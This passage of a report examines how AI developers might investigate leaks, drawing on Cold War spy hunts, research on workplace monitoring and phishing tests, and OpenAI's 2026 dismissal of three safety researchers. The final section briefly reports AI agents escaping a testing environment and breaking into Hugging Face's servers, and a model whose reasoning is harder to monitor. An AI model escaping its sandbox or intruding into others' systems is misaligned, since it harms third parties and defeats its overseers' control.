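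Ames's spending was a more useful clue. In November 1989, a colleague who knew that his wife did not come from a wealthy family reported that the couple seemed to be living beyond their means. An investigator found that Ames, who earned less than $70,000 a year, had bought a $540,000 house with no record of a mortgage. The investigator then left for a two-month training course, nobody took over the case, and when he returned he had to follow other leads. The joint unit finally obtained bank records in 1992 and found that many large deposits matched the dates of Ames's meetings with a Soviet diplomat. Until then, family money or emerald smuggling could have explained his wealth.

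The same investigator had already spent about a year on an innocent man. At that rate, one investigator would have needed about 29 years to check everyone on the shorter list. The innocent man was an officer in the Soviet division, and in 1988 a CIA employee reported that he was spending far more than he earned. He had known about some of the betrayed cases and had trouble with polygraph (lie detector) tests, but he showed that the money came from his spouse's inheritance. The CIA removed his access to sensitive operations anyway. Ames also said his money came from his wife's family, and in 1991 a CIA officer in Bogotá reported, on very limited information, that the family was financially stable and well connected. Both men's explanations sounded plausible, and only the dates of the deposits showed that Ames's was false.

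Decoys might have caught Ames late in his career. In June 1993 the FBI searched his office and found about 144 classified documents, most of them unrelated to his duties. But in 1985 he took material that his job entitled him to read, so a decoy placed outside that material would probably not have exposed the leak that did the most damage.

### Robert Hanssen

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for the Soviet Union and then Russia in three periods between 1979 and 2001. The FBI identified him only when it obtained a Russian intelligence file, although it could have exposed him earlier by checking its own computer records. *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, found that he had repeatedly searched the FBI's case system for his own name, his address and the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians. He also made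 thousands of searches for sensitive information he did not need for his work. The system could record all of these searches, but the FBI checked such records only after someone made an allegation.

A false espionage file would probably have attracted Hanssen, since he was looking for such files. But his repeated searches for his own address were already stronger evidence than accessing a decoy once would have been, because an innocent agent has little reason to make them. A decoy would have helped mainly by alerting a security team that was not reading its logs.

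Hanssen also took numbered Top Secret documents, which are a simple form of marked copy. The numbers did not help, because the FBI had no reliable record of where its most sensitive documents were. A developer that gives each manager a marked copy of an evaluation needs a reliable record of who received which copy and who borrowed it afterwards.

Robert Hanssen's colleagues at the FBI noticed several of his security breaches, but he always had an explanation. When technicians found that he had tried to install password-breaking software, he said he needed it to connect a colour printer. Earlier, he had broken into colleagues' computers and then reported it himself as a demonstration of poor security. Engineers at an AI company do similar things for honest reasons, so the company could easily believe a leaker's explanation or disbelieve an innocent employee's.

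Hanssen told investigators that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection very great, and Ames later said he might not have started if he had known that he faced a polygraph the next year. These statements give some support to announcing that canaries exist. But convicted spies have reasons to blame lax security, and Ames kept spying after passing that polygraph in 1986 and another in 1991.

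### Reality Winner

In May 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA) in Augusta, Georgia, mailed a classified report on Russian interference in the 2016 American election to The Intercept, a news site. Its reporters gave the government a copy to check whether it was genuine. According to the FBI's affidavit, the pages seemed to be creased, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out of the building. NSA records showed that six people had printed the report. Investigators checked their work computers and found that only Winner had exchanged emails with the news site.

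Those emails made Winner by far the most likely source of the six, although they had nothing to do with the leak. She had apparently asked for a podcast transcript. If the source was certainly one of the six, and if half of all leakers and one in 50 innocent employees had emailed the site from work, the emails would have raised the chance that Winner was the source from 17% to about 91%. A reporter had also told another contractor that the envelope bore an Augusta postmark. When FBI agents came to her house on 3 June, Winner admitted sending the document. She pleaded guilty in 2018 and was sentenced to 63 months.

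The copy that The Intercept published also carried faint yellow dots, which many colour printers add to encode the printer's serial number and the time of printing. Robert Graham, a security researcher, decoded them from the published pages. The affidavit does not mention the dots, and the investigators did not need them, but the investigation did depend on Winner having printed the report. If she had photographed her screen, the NSA would have had to start with everyone who had opened the document, as an AI developer would after a leak from a widely read safety evaluation.

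### The barium meal

Peter Wright, a former officer of the British security service MI5, described the "barium meal" test in his memoir *Spycatcher* (1987). It is named after the liquid that patients swallow so that a doctor can follow its path on an X-ray. The test is a targeted bait, so it works only if investigators can see whether the planted information reaches the rival service, for example through intercepted messages or a source inside that service.

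Wright presented the test as an established technique but gave no count of how often it succeeded, failed or misled. The test also did not settle his greatest suspicion, that Roger Hollis, the head of MI5 until 1965, had been a Soviet agent. MI5's authorised history rejected that charge in 2009.

A case from the Second World War gives better evidence that planted information can work, though it was used to identify a code word, not a person. In May 1942, American codebreakers suspected that "AF" in Japanese messages meant Midway Island. They had the base announce by radio that its water plant had broken down, and soon intercepted a Japanese message reporting that AF was short of water. Investigators of a leak usually can't read the recipient's messages as the codebreakers did. Rippling solved this problem with its empty Slack channel by watching the suspected employee's searches instead of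 its rival.

The CIA tried something like a barium meal after Ames's betrayal. It feared that the KGB was reading its messages to officers abroad, so in late 1985 it ran what the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence calls "probes and tests". The KGB showed no discernible reaction, which indicated that the messages were safe, according to *Beautiful in Another Context* (Orleans, 2025). That was probably correct, because the information had come from Ames. But the KGB might have received the bait and ignored it to protect its source. The tests covered only the communications, so they could not clear headquarters staff.

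The KGB also used its own bait to steer the hunt away from Ames. In May 1987 Aleksandr Zhomov, a KGB officer, offered to spy for the CIA. He predicted that the KGB would soon send false volunteers, and he gained credibility when it did. He then supplied an accurate list of the sources the KGB had arrested, but attributed every loss to brilliant Soviet surveillance and careless CIA work. Ames had already told the KGB which earlier false volunteers the CIA had detected, and Orleans argues that this helped the KGB design better ones. An insider who knows about a company's baits could similarly tell a rival which stories to ignore, or help it cast suspicion on somebody else.

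### Brian Kelley

While Hanssen was spying, the FBI spent years investigating Brian Kelley, a CIA officer whose job was catching spies. Kelley had opened the case against Felix Bloch, a State Department official suspected of working for Moscow, and the case collapsed after Hanssen warned the Russians. Kelley told CBS News' *To Catch A Spy* that only about seven people at the CIA had known of the Bloch investigation and that the FBI had ruled out the other six.

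Other evidence seemed to point to the CIA. According to FBI Studies (2023), a Russian source had mistakenly reported that the spy worked there. Kelley knew about several of the betrayed cases, and the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General considered it understandable that the FBI initially suspected him.

Agents secretly searched Kelley's house, tapped his phones and followed him. They found a hand-drawn map of his jogging routes in a nearby park where the FBI had seen Russian agents, and mistook the marks on it for places where he left documents. Hanssen lived even closer to the park than Kelley did.

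The FBI then set traps. It invented an investigation of a non-existent defector and told Kelley he had to take a polygraph test to join it. He passed. Later an FBI agent posing as a Russian intelligence officer came to his door, warned him he was in danger, and told him to go to a metro station the next evening, where someone would meet him to help him leave the country with a passport. Kelley reported the visit the next morning to a senior FBI official, who was leading the hunt for the spy.

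According to his lawyer, the investigators took both results as signs of guilt, reasoning that he had passed the polygraph because he was an "ice man" and had reported the visitor because he was a brilliant spy who recognised the trap. The lawyer had reason to make the FBI look foolish, but the official review broadly supports his account. It found that the squad was so committed to its theory that it "lost a measure of objectivity".

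In August 1999, investigators confronted Kelley at CIA headquarters, told him they knew he was a spy and showed him the jogging map. The Bend Bulletin's *Brian Kelley, 68, U.S. agent accused of being KGB spy* (2011) reports that they warned him he might well face a capital charge. The FBI also questioned his relatives and colleagues. The CIA suspended him on full pay for about a year and a half, although eight of the roughly 25 investigators believed him, according to CBS News.

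To get proof, the FBI offered money for information in Moscow. Earley reports that the bureau paid a Russian intelligence officer $7 million for material that included a recording of the spy talking to his handler. The voice on the tape was not Kelley's. Some investigators argued that Kelley was too clever to make the call himself and had used an intermediary. Then an FBI employee recognised the voice as Hanssen's.

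#### When a suspect passes the test

Kelley's report of the false Russian should have lowered the investigators' suspicion of him, or at worst left it unchanged. Suppose they were 80% sure of his guilt, and an innocent officer had a 90% chance of reporting such a visitor. If a spy had only a 10% chance of doing so, their confidence should have fallen to about 31%. If a spy had a 50% chance, it should have fallen to 69%. A master spy who always behaved like an innocent officer would also have had a 90% chance, so their confidence should have stayed at 80%. It should have risen only if spies were more likely than innocent officers to report such a visitor.

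The polygraph is harder to judge, because Ames had passed it twice while spying. The investigators had good reason to give a pass little weight, but a pass was still not evidence of guilt.

David Szady, who ran the investigation, told CBS News that the information the FBI had received clearly pointed to the CIA, and that the FBI's persistence eventually caught Hanssen. Much of the early evidence did point to the CIA, but his defense does not explain why the FBI kept the same suspect after the searches, surveillance and traps had produced nothing conclusive. The official review found that several senior managers seriously doubted Kelley's guilt. The FBI still sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that was written as if there were no doubt and left out important weaknesses in the case.

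An AI developer could reduce this risk by writing down, before it sets bait, what each possible response would mean and which result would lead it to drop the suspect. Someone outside the investigation should keep that record and compare it with the outcome. If investigators can't name any response that would lower their suspicion, the bait can only harm the employee.

### James Angleton's hunt at the CIA

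An earlier hunt did much wider damage without finding a spy. James Angleton, the CIA's chief of counterintelligence until 1974, believed the KGB had a highly placed agent inside the CIA. His main source was Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who had defected in 1961. Golitsyn described an agent code-named Sasha, whose real name probably began with K and who had served in Germany.

Many loyal officers fitted some part of this description. Counts of those investigated vary with the definition of a suspect. Tom Mangold, in *Cold Warrior* (1991), reported that about 40 officers were on the list and 14 were closely investigated. David Wise, in *Molehunt* (1992), reported that as many as 120 came under some suspicion. There is no agreed count of ruined careers. The Stacks Reader's *The Shadow of the Mole* describes mass resignations among counterintelligence staff who were convinced that the KGB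 had penetrated the CIA.

Peter Karlow, whose name began with K and who had worked in Germany, lost his job in 1963. Paul Garbler, who had been the CIA's first station chief in Moscow, was later posted to Trinidad. Richard Kovich was denied promotions. None of them knew at first why his career had stalled, so none could answer the suspicion. In 1980 Congress passed a law allowing the CIA to compensate officers whom the mole hunt had harmed. Garbler and Kovich received payments, and in 1989 Karlow received nearly $500,000 and a medal.

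Angleton's theory also cast suspicion on people who gave the CIA helpful evidence. Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who defected in 1964, contradicted Golitsyn, and the CIA kept him in solitary confinement for years before accepting that he was genuine. Yuri Loginov, another KGB officer giving the CIA information, told the agency that Nosenko's defection was real. According to *Spy Swap*, this damaged Loginov's credibility with Angleton, who arranged for South Africa to arrest him in 1967. By the 1970s Clare Petty, a member of Angleton's staff, had concluded that Angleton was the most likely Soviet agent.

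Orleans quotes Paul Redmond, a later CIA counterintelligence chief, as saying that Angleton's staff paralysed operations against the Soviet bloc by assuming that the KGB knew of and controlled all of them. A security team at an AI developer could do similar damage on a smaller scale if it treated every unexplained leak as proof of a spy and kept barring more staff from projects.

### Scientists wrongly accused over China

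AI developers employ many researchers born outside the United States, including many from China. Linwei Ding's theft of trade secrets from Google shows that the risk of an employee stealing to benefit a Chinese company is real. Two American cases from 2014 and 2015 show how easily investigators can mistake ordinary scientific contacts for spying.

Sherry Chen was a hydrologist who forecast floods for the National Weather Service in Ohio. In 2012 she met a Chinese water official whom she had known as a student, and he asked her how the United States paid for reservoir repairs. She looked for public information, asked colleagues about it and used an office password to enter a restricted database of dams. One of the people she asked reported her. The FBI arrested her in October 2014, and prosecutors charged her with unlawfully downloading data and lying to investigators, but dropped the case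 a week before trial. The government still dismissed her in 2016. Two years later, a judge at the board that hears federal employment appeals called her the victim of "a gross injustice" and ordered her reinstatement, which the Commerce Department resisted. The department settled with her in November 2022 for about $1.8 million.

A colleague's tip had also led investigators to Ames, and it mattered because bank records could later confirm or refute it. In Chen's case, investigators had a database login and a foreign acquaintance, but no evidence that she had given anyone a secret. An AI company that finds that a Chinese-born researcher's account accessed a decoy would make the same mistake if it treated a friendship formed at a Beijing conference as confirmation.

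The case against Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University in Philadelphia, was based on a technical misunderstanding. FBI agents arrested him at gunpoint in May 2015, and prosecutors accused him of sending Chinese colleagues the design of a "pocket heater", a restricted device for making superconducting films. Physicists, including one of the heater's inventors, explained that the drawings in his emails showed a different device. Prosecutors dropped the charges that September. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed part of his lawsuit against the government to continue.

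The investigators had the complete emails, so more surveillance would not have corrected the error. They needed someone who could understand the drawings. Security staff at an AI company could just as easily confuse a secret training method with a similar one in a published paper. They should consult a researcher outside the dispute before accusing anyone.

### The costs of a false accusation

The people accused were officially cleared late, and compensation covered only part of their losses. The FBI apologised to Kelley five months after Hanssen's arrest, and only under pressure from Congress, according to The Washington Times (2011). Chen waited eight years for her settlement and Karlow waited 26 years for his. An employee whom an AI company clears privately may recover even less, especially if colleagues have already heard about the investigation.

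Suspicion of one researcher can also harm colleagues with a similar background. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage, and ended it in 2022 after criticism that it had encouraged bias. Near the end of the programme, Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 academics of Chinese descent in the United States. In results published in 2023, 72% said they did not feel safe as researchers there and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Worried academics may have been more likely to answer, and hostility during the pandemic probably contributed to their fears. But if an accusation drove several researchers to a competitor, an AI developer could lose more knowledge than it had lost through the original leak.

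The employer also loses the work of the person it wrongly suspects. Kelley's suspension kept one of the CIA's best spy catchers at home while a spy was active. The reaction against a bad hunt can weaken the next one. Redmond said the backlash against Angleton in the mid-1970s destroyed counterintelligence at the CIA. When the CIA's Soviet sources began to disappear ten years later, the agency took more than a year to assign even four people to find out why.

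Suspecting the wrong person also gives the real leaker more time. In the search for Hanssen, the FBI did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees until late 2000. The false suspicion of Kelley also helped to restart the spying. Hanssen had been inactive for years when, in the spring of 1999, he found files about the hunt that FBI staff had mistakenly put on the case system. He learned Kelley's name within a day and decided to warn the Russians to "save" him. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General attributes Hanssen's return to spying that July to this discovery and his debts. Over the next 16 months, he gave the Russians the names of people under investigation for espionage, information about two of the FBI's Russian sources and a large stack of classified documents.

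## Workplace studies: how monitoring and deception affect employees

A false accusation harms one employee and the people close to them. A canary programme can also affect thousands of employees who are never suspected, if they learn that their employer sets traps. The most closely related research covers electronic monitoring at work and simulated phishing, in which employers send staff imitations of the emails criminals use to steal passwords.

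### Electronic monitoring

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) combined 73 samples with 17,512 people. The paper was a draft, so its figures are provisional. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples. The two analyses probably share many studies, so they do not independently confirm each other.

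Both report correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no relationship. A positive number means that monitored people had more of the outcome.

| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (no clear effect) | −0.10 |
| Performance | 0.05 (no clear effect) | −0.01 (no clear effect) |
| Feeling that privacy was invaded | 0.34 | Not studied |
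| Rule-breaking at work | Not studied | 0.09 |

Most of these effects are small. If a company monitors half of its staff, a correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and stress means that about 54% of the monitored employees and 46% of the others are more stressed than the typical employee. A correlation of 0.19 gives a split of 58% to 42%. The effect on privacy is larger, at 64% to 36%, but that estimate comes from only four samples.

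Rule-breaking is the outcome most relevant to leaks, but the evidence on it is limited. Siegel and colleagues had 11 samples with about 2,800 people in total, and the rule-breaking measured included browsing the internet during working hours. Results also varied widely between studies. If the true correlations follow a bell curve with the spread the researchers estimated, monitoring is associated with less rule-breaking in more than a quarter of settings.

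It is also unclear how much of the stress comes from the monitoring. The correlation with stress was 0.16 in field studies and zero in laboratory studies. Laboratory sessions may be too short to cause lasting stress. In one, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. But many field studies took place in call centres, where the work may be stressful for other reasons.

Most of this monitoring measured how well or how fast people worked, which a canary does not do. When monitoring gave workers feedback, it correlated 0.27 with stress and −0.31 with job satisfaction. Without feedback, neither correlation was clearly different from zero. A canary that never scores anyone's work might therefore cause less stress than a call-centre dashboard. But Ravid and colleagues found similar levels of stress whatever reason the employer gave for monitoring, so a security purpose may not reassure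 people much.

### Whether monitoring makes people break rules

A canary programme would defeat its purpose if it made employees more willing to leak. Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, argue that monitoring can have this kind of effect. They first surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that monitored employees were substantially more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, damage property, steal office equipment and deliberately work slowly.

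The survey can't show whether the monitoring or the rule-breaking came first, since an employer may introduce monitoring because its staff break rules. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which another 200 employees completed a series of tasks. They told half the employees that they would work under electronic surveillance, then gave everyone a chance to cheat. The group that expected surveillance cheated more.

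Thiel and colleagues attribute this to a weaker sense of personal responsibility. People under surveillance were more likely to say that the authority figure in charge of the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour. If someone else is responsible for catching misconduct, an employee may feel less need to restrain themselves. The researchers also varied how respectfully the administrator behaved and whether participants received the cash they had been promised. Monitored participants who felt fairly treated cheated less.

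The article gives no cheating rates, so readers can't judge the size of the effect. It also adds little independent support for the small correlation with rule-breaking in Siegel and colleagues' meta-analysis, because that analysis included earlier work by Thiel's group.

*The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* reports a different experiment, in which 10% of participants stole and monitoring did not change that rate. Monitoring did make workers less punctual, which the researchers interpret as retaliation for distrust. It improved the quality of their work only when the incentives were harsh. An AI developer that monitors its staff might similarly see no change in leaks but get less voluntary help from them, such as reviewing a colleague's safety evaluation.

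Thiel and colleagues also accept that monitoring can deter specific offences, such as theft by restaurant workers, when employees know they will be fired if caught. A decoy resembles this narrower kind of monitoring because it responds to one act. But it can deter only employees who know the company uses decoys, and those employees may also feel distrusted.

### Simulated phishing

Employers who test their staff with fake phishing emails deliberately deceive them, as do employers who plant canaries. An employee who clicks the link usually sees a page explaining the mistake. Much of the research on these tests is about whether they teach people anything, but it also provides the best available evidence on how staff respond to being tricked.

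The largest trial took place at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight monthly phishing tests of 19,789 employees in 2023. The hospital randomly assigned staff to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page when they clicked a phishing link. On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group.

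The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about the vacation policy. The security team that writes the bait therefore largely decides how many innocent people fall for it. Similarly, a canary file named "Planned layoffs" could catch many more innocent employees than one named "Checkpoint 450000", even if it caught no more thieves.

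In the first month, 9.7% of the hospital's employees clicked, and by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. An employer that treated one click as a sign of bad character would have suspected most of the staff. The hospital assured employees that their results would not affect their jobs.

#### Resentment and trust

Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, interviewed employees after a trial at a Swiss company. The interviews came closer to measuring trust than the click rates and training results, which don't measure it. The company sent three test emails to 4,554 staff over six weeks without telling them about the study. Afterwards, it explained the experiment and gave them 60 days to withdraw, and 14 did.

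Of about 200 employees invited to an interview, 25 accepted. Most of them approved of the tests, and some were glad to have made their mistake in an exercise rather than a real attack. A minority were annoyed. The researchers warn that the volunteers may be unusually interested in the subject or may have felt under scrutiny. The company had also run such tests for years, so employees had time to get used to them or leave.

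Some interviewees misunderstood what had happened. One thought the training page was a tool the IT department had built to stop real attacks. Another, who had failed two tests, was confident they had never received a real phishing email at work. Canaries could cause a similar mistake. An engineer who finds a real access key in a public folder may assume it is a honeytoken and leave it there.

*Breaking the Stigma* (Sjouwerman, 2025) reports more favourable views of simulated phishing. In a survey of people in several countries who use a laptop for work, 90.1% considered it relevant and 90.7% agreed that it made them more aware of real attacks. KnowBe4, which published the survey, sells these tests. An employee can also think a test is useful and still resent the particular email it used.

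The worst reactions have followed tests that promised something employees badly wanted. Bentham's Gaze's *Still treating users as the enemy* (2021) discusses fake bonus offers at GoDaddy and the Chicago Tribune, and calls recent phishing tests entrapment because almost everyone would click on the messages. In Canada, NL Health Services sent staff a test email that thanked them for their work and invited them to request a "June Holiday". PhishingBox's *NL Health Services' phishing test shows why cybersecurity training needs trust* describes how swiftly unions reacted, as their members had been short-staffed and denied leave. The interim chief executive said the organisation would review how it designed future exercises.

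These cases became news because the tests went badly wrong, so they don't show how often tests cause resentment, but they suggest some subjects to avoid. At an AI developer, a false memo about bonuses, redundancies or a concealed danger would attract employees with honest reasons to care, who would have good reason to be angry when they discovered the trick.

#### Reporting mistakes

A security team depends on employees to report suspicious messages and admit their own errors. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) studied more than 14,000 participants at one company and found that staff kept reporting suspicious emails throughout 15 months of phishing tests. These reports helped the company detect new attacks quickly. However, the training page shown to employees who clicked could make them more likely to fall for later phishing emails.

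That result is reassuring about whether employees will forward strange emails, which is a way of being helpful. But they may stop reporting that they clicked on a link and entered their password long before they stop forwarding emails, because they would be admitting a mistake.

Critics had said that simulated phishing damages trust and discourages employees from reporting incidents, but CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, noted that some of these claims had not been tested directly. It ran a laboratory experiment that varied the training and punishment people received after clicking. CREST's *Phishing your staff* concludes that the tests can help train employees, but some versions can harm people's psychological wellbeing. It also warns that fear of punishment can stop employees from reporting incidents.

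Being open about test results may help. *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company* (2023) describes a small company that presented the results of its first phishing test at staff meetings. Employees then reported more phishing emails to the support team, and in the second test 19 of 83 recipients alerted the team. The paper concludes that the company's transparency prevented the feared harms. But the study had no comparison group whose employer kept the results secret, so the increase may have come from the test reminding people about phishing.

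### Support from the employer

In 2016, researchers in Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme, which studies insider threats, proposed "positive incentives" as an alternative to relying on surveillance. Under this approach, an employer supports its staff, helps them form good relationships with colleagues and gives them work they care about. Employees who believe the company will treat them fairly when they have a problem should have less reason to steal from it. The researchers described their project as exploratory and intended these measures to complement security controls rather than replace them.

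*Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a theory by economists that some employees cheat whenever they would benefit, while others hold back out of goodwill towards their employer. Strict monitoring may deter the employees who cheat for gain but erode the goodwill of the others.

QIC-WD's *Counterproductive Work Behavior*, a summary of meta-analyses, reports more misconduct among people who face job insecurity, burnout or exclusion by colleagues, and less among those with ethical leaders. Much of this evidence is correlational, and colleagues may exclude an employee because of earlier misconduct.

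Experiments provide better evidence of cause and effect. Fair treatment reduced cheating among the monitored participants in Thiel's study. *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2021) presents causal evidence, from people paid to do online tasks, that an employer can reduce misconduct by communicating its values. However, these participants worked for the employer only briefly and could gain little by cheating.

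Serious leaks differ greatly from ordinary misconduct, so findings about one may not apply to the other. A company that treats people well may have fewer employees who take long breaks, but not necessarily fewer spies. Ames sold secrets for money, and Ding hoped to build his own company. Support seems more likely to prevent leaks by employees who are angry about a denied promotion, or who would tell a manager about a safety problem if they expected the manager to listen.

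An AI developer could hardly test whether better support reduces leaks, because leaks are so rare. If 5 of every 5,000 employees leaked in a year and better support reduced that to 4, a trial would need about 350,000 employees in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The developer would have to measure something more common, such as whether employees report problems, and assume that leaks follow the same pattern.

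Supporting employees also doesn't alert the company when someone leaks anyway. A company could combine support with canaries, provided that employees who learn about the canaries still believe the company supports them.

### Do decoys intrude less than reading messages?

Defenders of decoys can argue that they monitor objects rather than people, since a decoy file records nothing about an employee who never accesses it. By contrast, OpenAI's reported system for finding press sources can search everyone's Slack messages and emails. Rippling needed a log of employees' searches to learn that one of them had searched for "Deel" thousands of times.

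Research on monitoring gives this argument some support. Ravid and colleagues rank monitoring of thoughts, feelings and personal messages as the most invasive, followed by monitoring of a person's body or location, and then of their work on a task. They found that more invasive monitoring correlated with a lower sense of autonomy (−0.22) and fairness (−0.16) among employees. Jeske and Santuzzi (2015), in *Monitoring what and how*, surveyed 190 student workers and found lower job satisfaction and commitment among those whose employers monitored them closely, for example by camera or by recording chats and phone calls.

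The evidence is weaker for stress. Ravid and colleagues found that monitoring had a correlation with stress of 0.17 when employers monitored tasks and 0.22 when they monitored the person, but the difference was not statistically significant. They did not study decoys, which monitor neither a person's work nor their body.

The argument also applies to some canaries better than others. Each marked copy contains a hidden identifier for its recipient, which nobody reads unless the document leaks. Targeted bait works by lying to a particular person. An employee might reasonably object more to a false launch date from their manager than to software that logs which files they open, even if the software collects far more information.

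An alarm can also lead to more intrusive monitoring. To find out why someone opened a decoy, investigators may read that person's messages and check their downloads. If decoys raise 50 false alarms a month, 50 innocent people could have their correspondence examined. Decoys reduce intrusion overall only if they replace broader monitoring and the company limits what investigators may read after an alarm.

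### Designing a canary programme that staff can trust

The main decoy experiments measured how often people touched decoys, how many false alarms followed and how attackers changed their plans, but not whether employees trusted their employer less afterwards. Research-based advice on trust therefore comes from studies of monitoring and phishing.

A developer could collect direct evidence at little cost by announcing its canary programme in some randomly chosen offices several months before the others, and surveying employees anonymously in all of them before and after the first announcement. The survey should ask whether employees trust the company, would admit a security mistake and feel free to read other teams' work. The last question matters because researchers who are afraid of opening the wrong file may repeat experiments their colleagues have already done.

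#### Announcing the programme

The evidence is strongest for telling staff that canaries exist. In the studies Ravid and colleagues compared, more transparent monitoring correlated with job satisfaction (0.38) and with feeling supported by the employer (0.37). These are among the largest effects in their analysis, though the estimates are imprecise and come from only four or five samples each. Thiel and colleagues cite a survey in which explaining the scope and purpose of monitoring raised employees' acceptance by about 70%.

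Canaries can still work when employees know about them. A warning did not change the behaviour of database users in one experiment, though it made some professional attackers more cautious. The company can also keep the canaries' locations secret.

How a company explains the purpose of monitoring may affect how employees react. The correlation between monitoring and employees' attitudes was −0.20 when employers monitored performance or tried to prevent losses. It was 0.05 when the purpose was safety or administration, but that figure comes from only three samples. Staff at an AI developer may therefore accept decoys around model weights more readily if the company explains how a theft could endanger the public than if it talks only about trade secrets. They are unlikely to believe that explanation if the company also uses the programme to find people who embarrass it in the press.

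Lain and colleagues suggest replacing surprise phishing tests with drills, in which employees receive an email labelled as a test and are asked to report it. A canary programme could similarly place a clearly labelled practice decoy in a shared folder. Anyone could open it and see what the security team receives, how soon someone contacts them and what happens to the record.

#### Who sees the alerts

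The 2021 six-week Swiss trial also tested a mild threat. Some employees who failed a test received an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that another failure would mean compulsory training. Of the 136 people in this group who failed at least once, 2 failed all three tests, compared with 10 of 127 in the group that received neither warnings nor training. The researchers credit the reminder rather than the threat, because training pages without a threat worked about as well.

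They did not test whether copying in the manager added anything or made employees less willing to admit mistakes. Involving managers seems hard to justify for canaries. In the earlier example of a 5,000-person company with 50 false alarms and two true ones, managers would receive notices about 50 innocent people and might remember those notices when deciding promotions. A small security team could instead ask the employee for an explanation, resolve the ordinary cases and delete the names after a fixed period. UC San Diego Health's promise that test results would not affect anyone's job is a useful model for handling employees who touch a canary by accident.

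#### Independent review

None of these studies tested whether an independent reviewer increases trust, but there is indirect evidence on control and fairness. Ravid and colleagues found that employees saw monitoring as fairer when they had more control over it, with a correlation of 0.26. Thiel and colleagues recommend letting staff help decide when surveillance is appropriate and then keeping to the agreed limits.

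A reviewer chosen partly by employees could give them some of that control without revealing where the canaries are. The reviewer might approve each targeted bait in advance, check that it does not exploit pay, leave or fears about safety, and publish the number of false alarms each year. Brian Kelley's case is a stronger reason to have such a reviewer than the workplace studies are, because the investigators who set traps for him also interpreted his responses.

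## Leaks about safety: the OpenAI dismissals and the law on whistleblowing

The employees who know most about a model's dangers often discuss those dangers with outsiders as part of their job. On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside safety organisation. The researchers deny wrongdoing, and OpenAI has not published its evidence.

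### The three dismissals in 2026

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni worked on chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how well people can detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Jasmine Wang co-led a programme on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Korbak and Balesni had also helped investigate an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face. OpenAI asked METR to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

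*OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (Riley, 2026) reports that OpenAI, in its first statement, accused the three of breaking its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. The company described a pattern of misconduct but did not say what the information was or who received it.

The inquiry reportedly began with a leak to The Information, which published an article on 1 September about Astra, an OpenAI model whose design was said to improve performance while making its reasoning harder for people to read. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises a later Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings in September, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted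 messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research.

The phones reportedly showed that the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt. This is weak evidence of a leak, since people also use the setting for ordinary privacy. The setting also deletes messages that might have cleared the researchers. California restricts employers' access to employees' personal messages, but an employer may ask for messages it reasonably believes are relevant to a misconduct investigation if it uses them only for that investigation.

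The company's statements, the researchers' letter and the press reports don't mention a decoy, a marked copy or bait. OpenAI may have used one of these without disclosing it. It may also have used its system for matching news articles with internal documents, though nobody has reported that it did.

#### The open letter and the reply

On 8 October, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni answer several allegations separately in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. OpenAI has said little in public about any of the allegations.

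| Allegation | The researchers' account | OpenAI's public account |
|---|---|---|
| They leaked the Astra story | None of them was the source, and the story undermined their own work | Has not publicly accused them of it |
| Korbak communicated improperly with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and the company was still writing its rules for the investigation | Has not linked the dismissals to METR |
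| Balesni shared too much with outsiders | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material | No details |
| Wang opened an executive's email | She clicked on it by accident, through access she had asked to have removed | No details |
| Someone shared a memo written for the board | The company never raised this with them | No details |

Korbak's account conflicts with the company's. He says OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described multiple policy violations but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI objected to a particular message or file and not to his contact with METR, but then the company could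 probably have described the breach without revealing the confidential material.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had disclosed. It denied dismissing them for raising concerns and praised their willingness to challenge ideas, according to AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). Balesni had written that he believed the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

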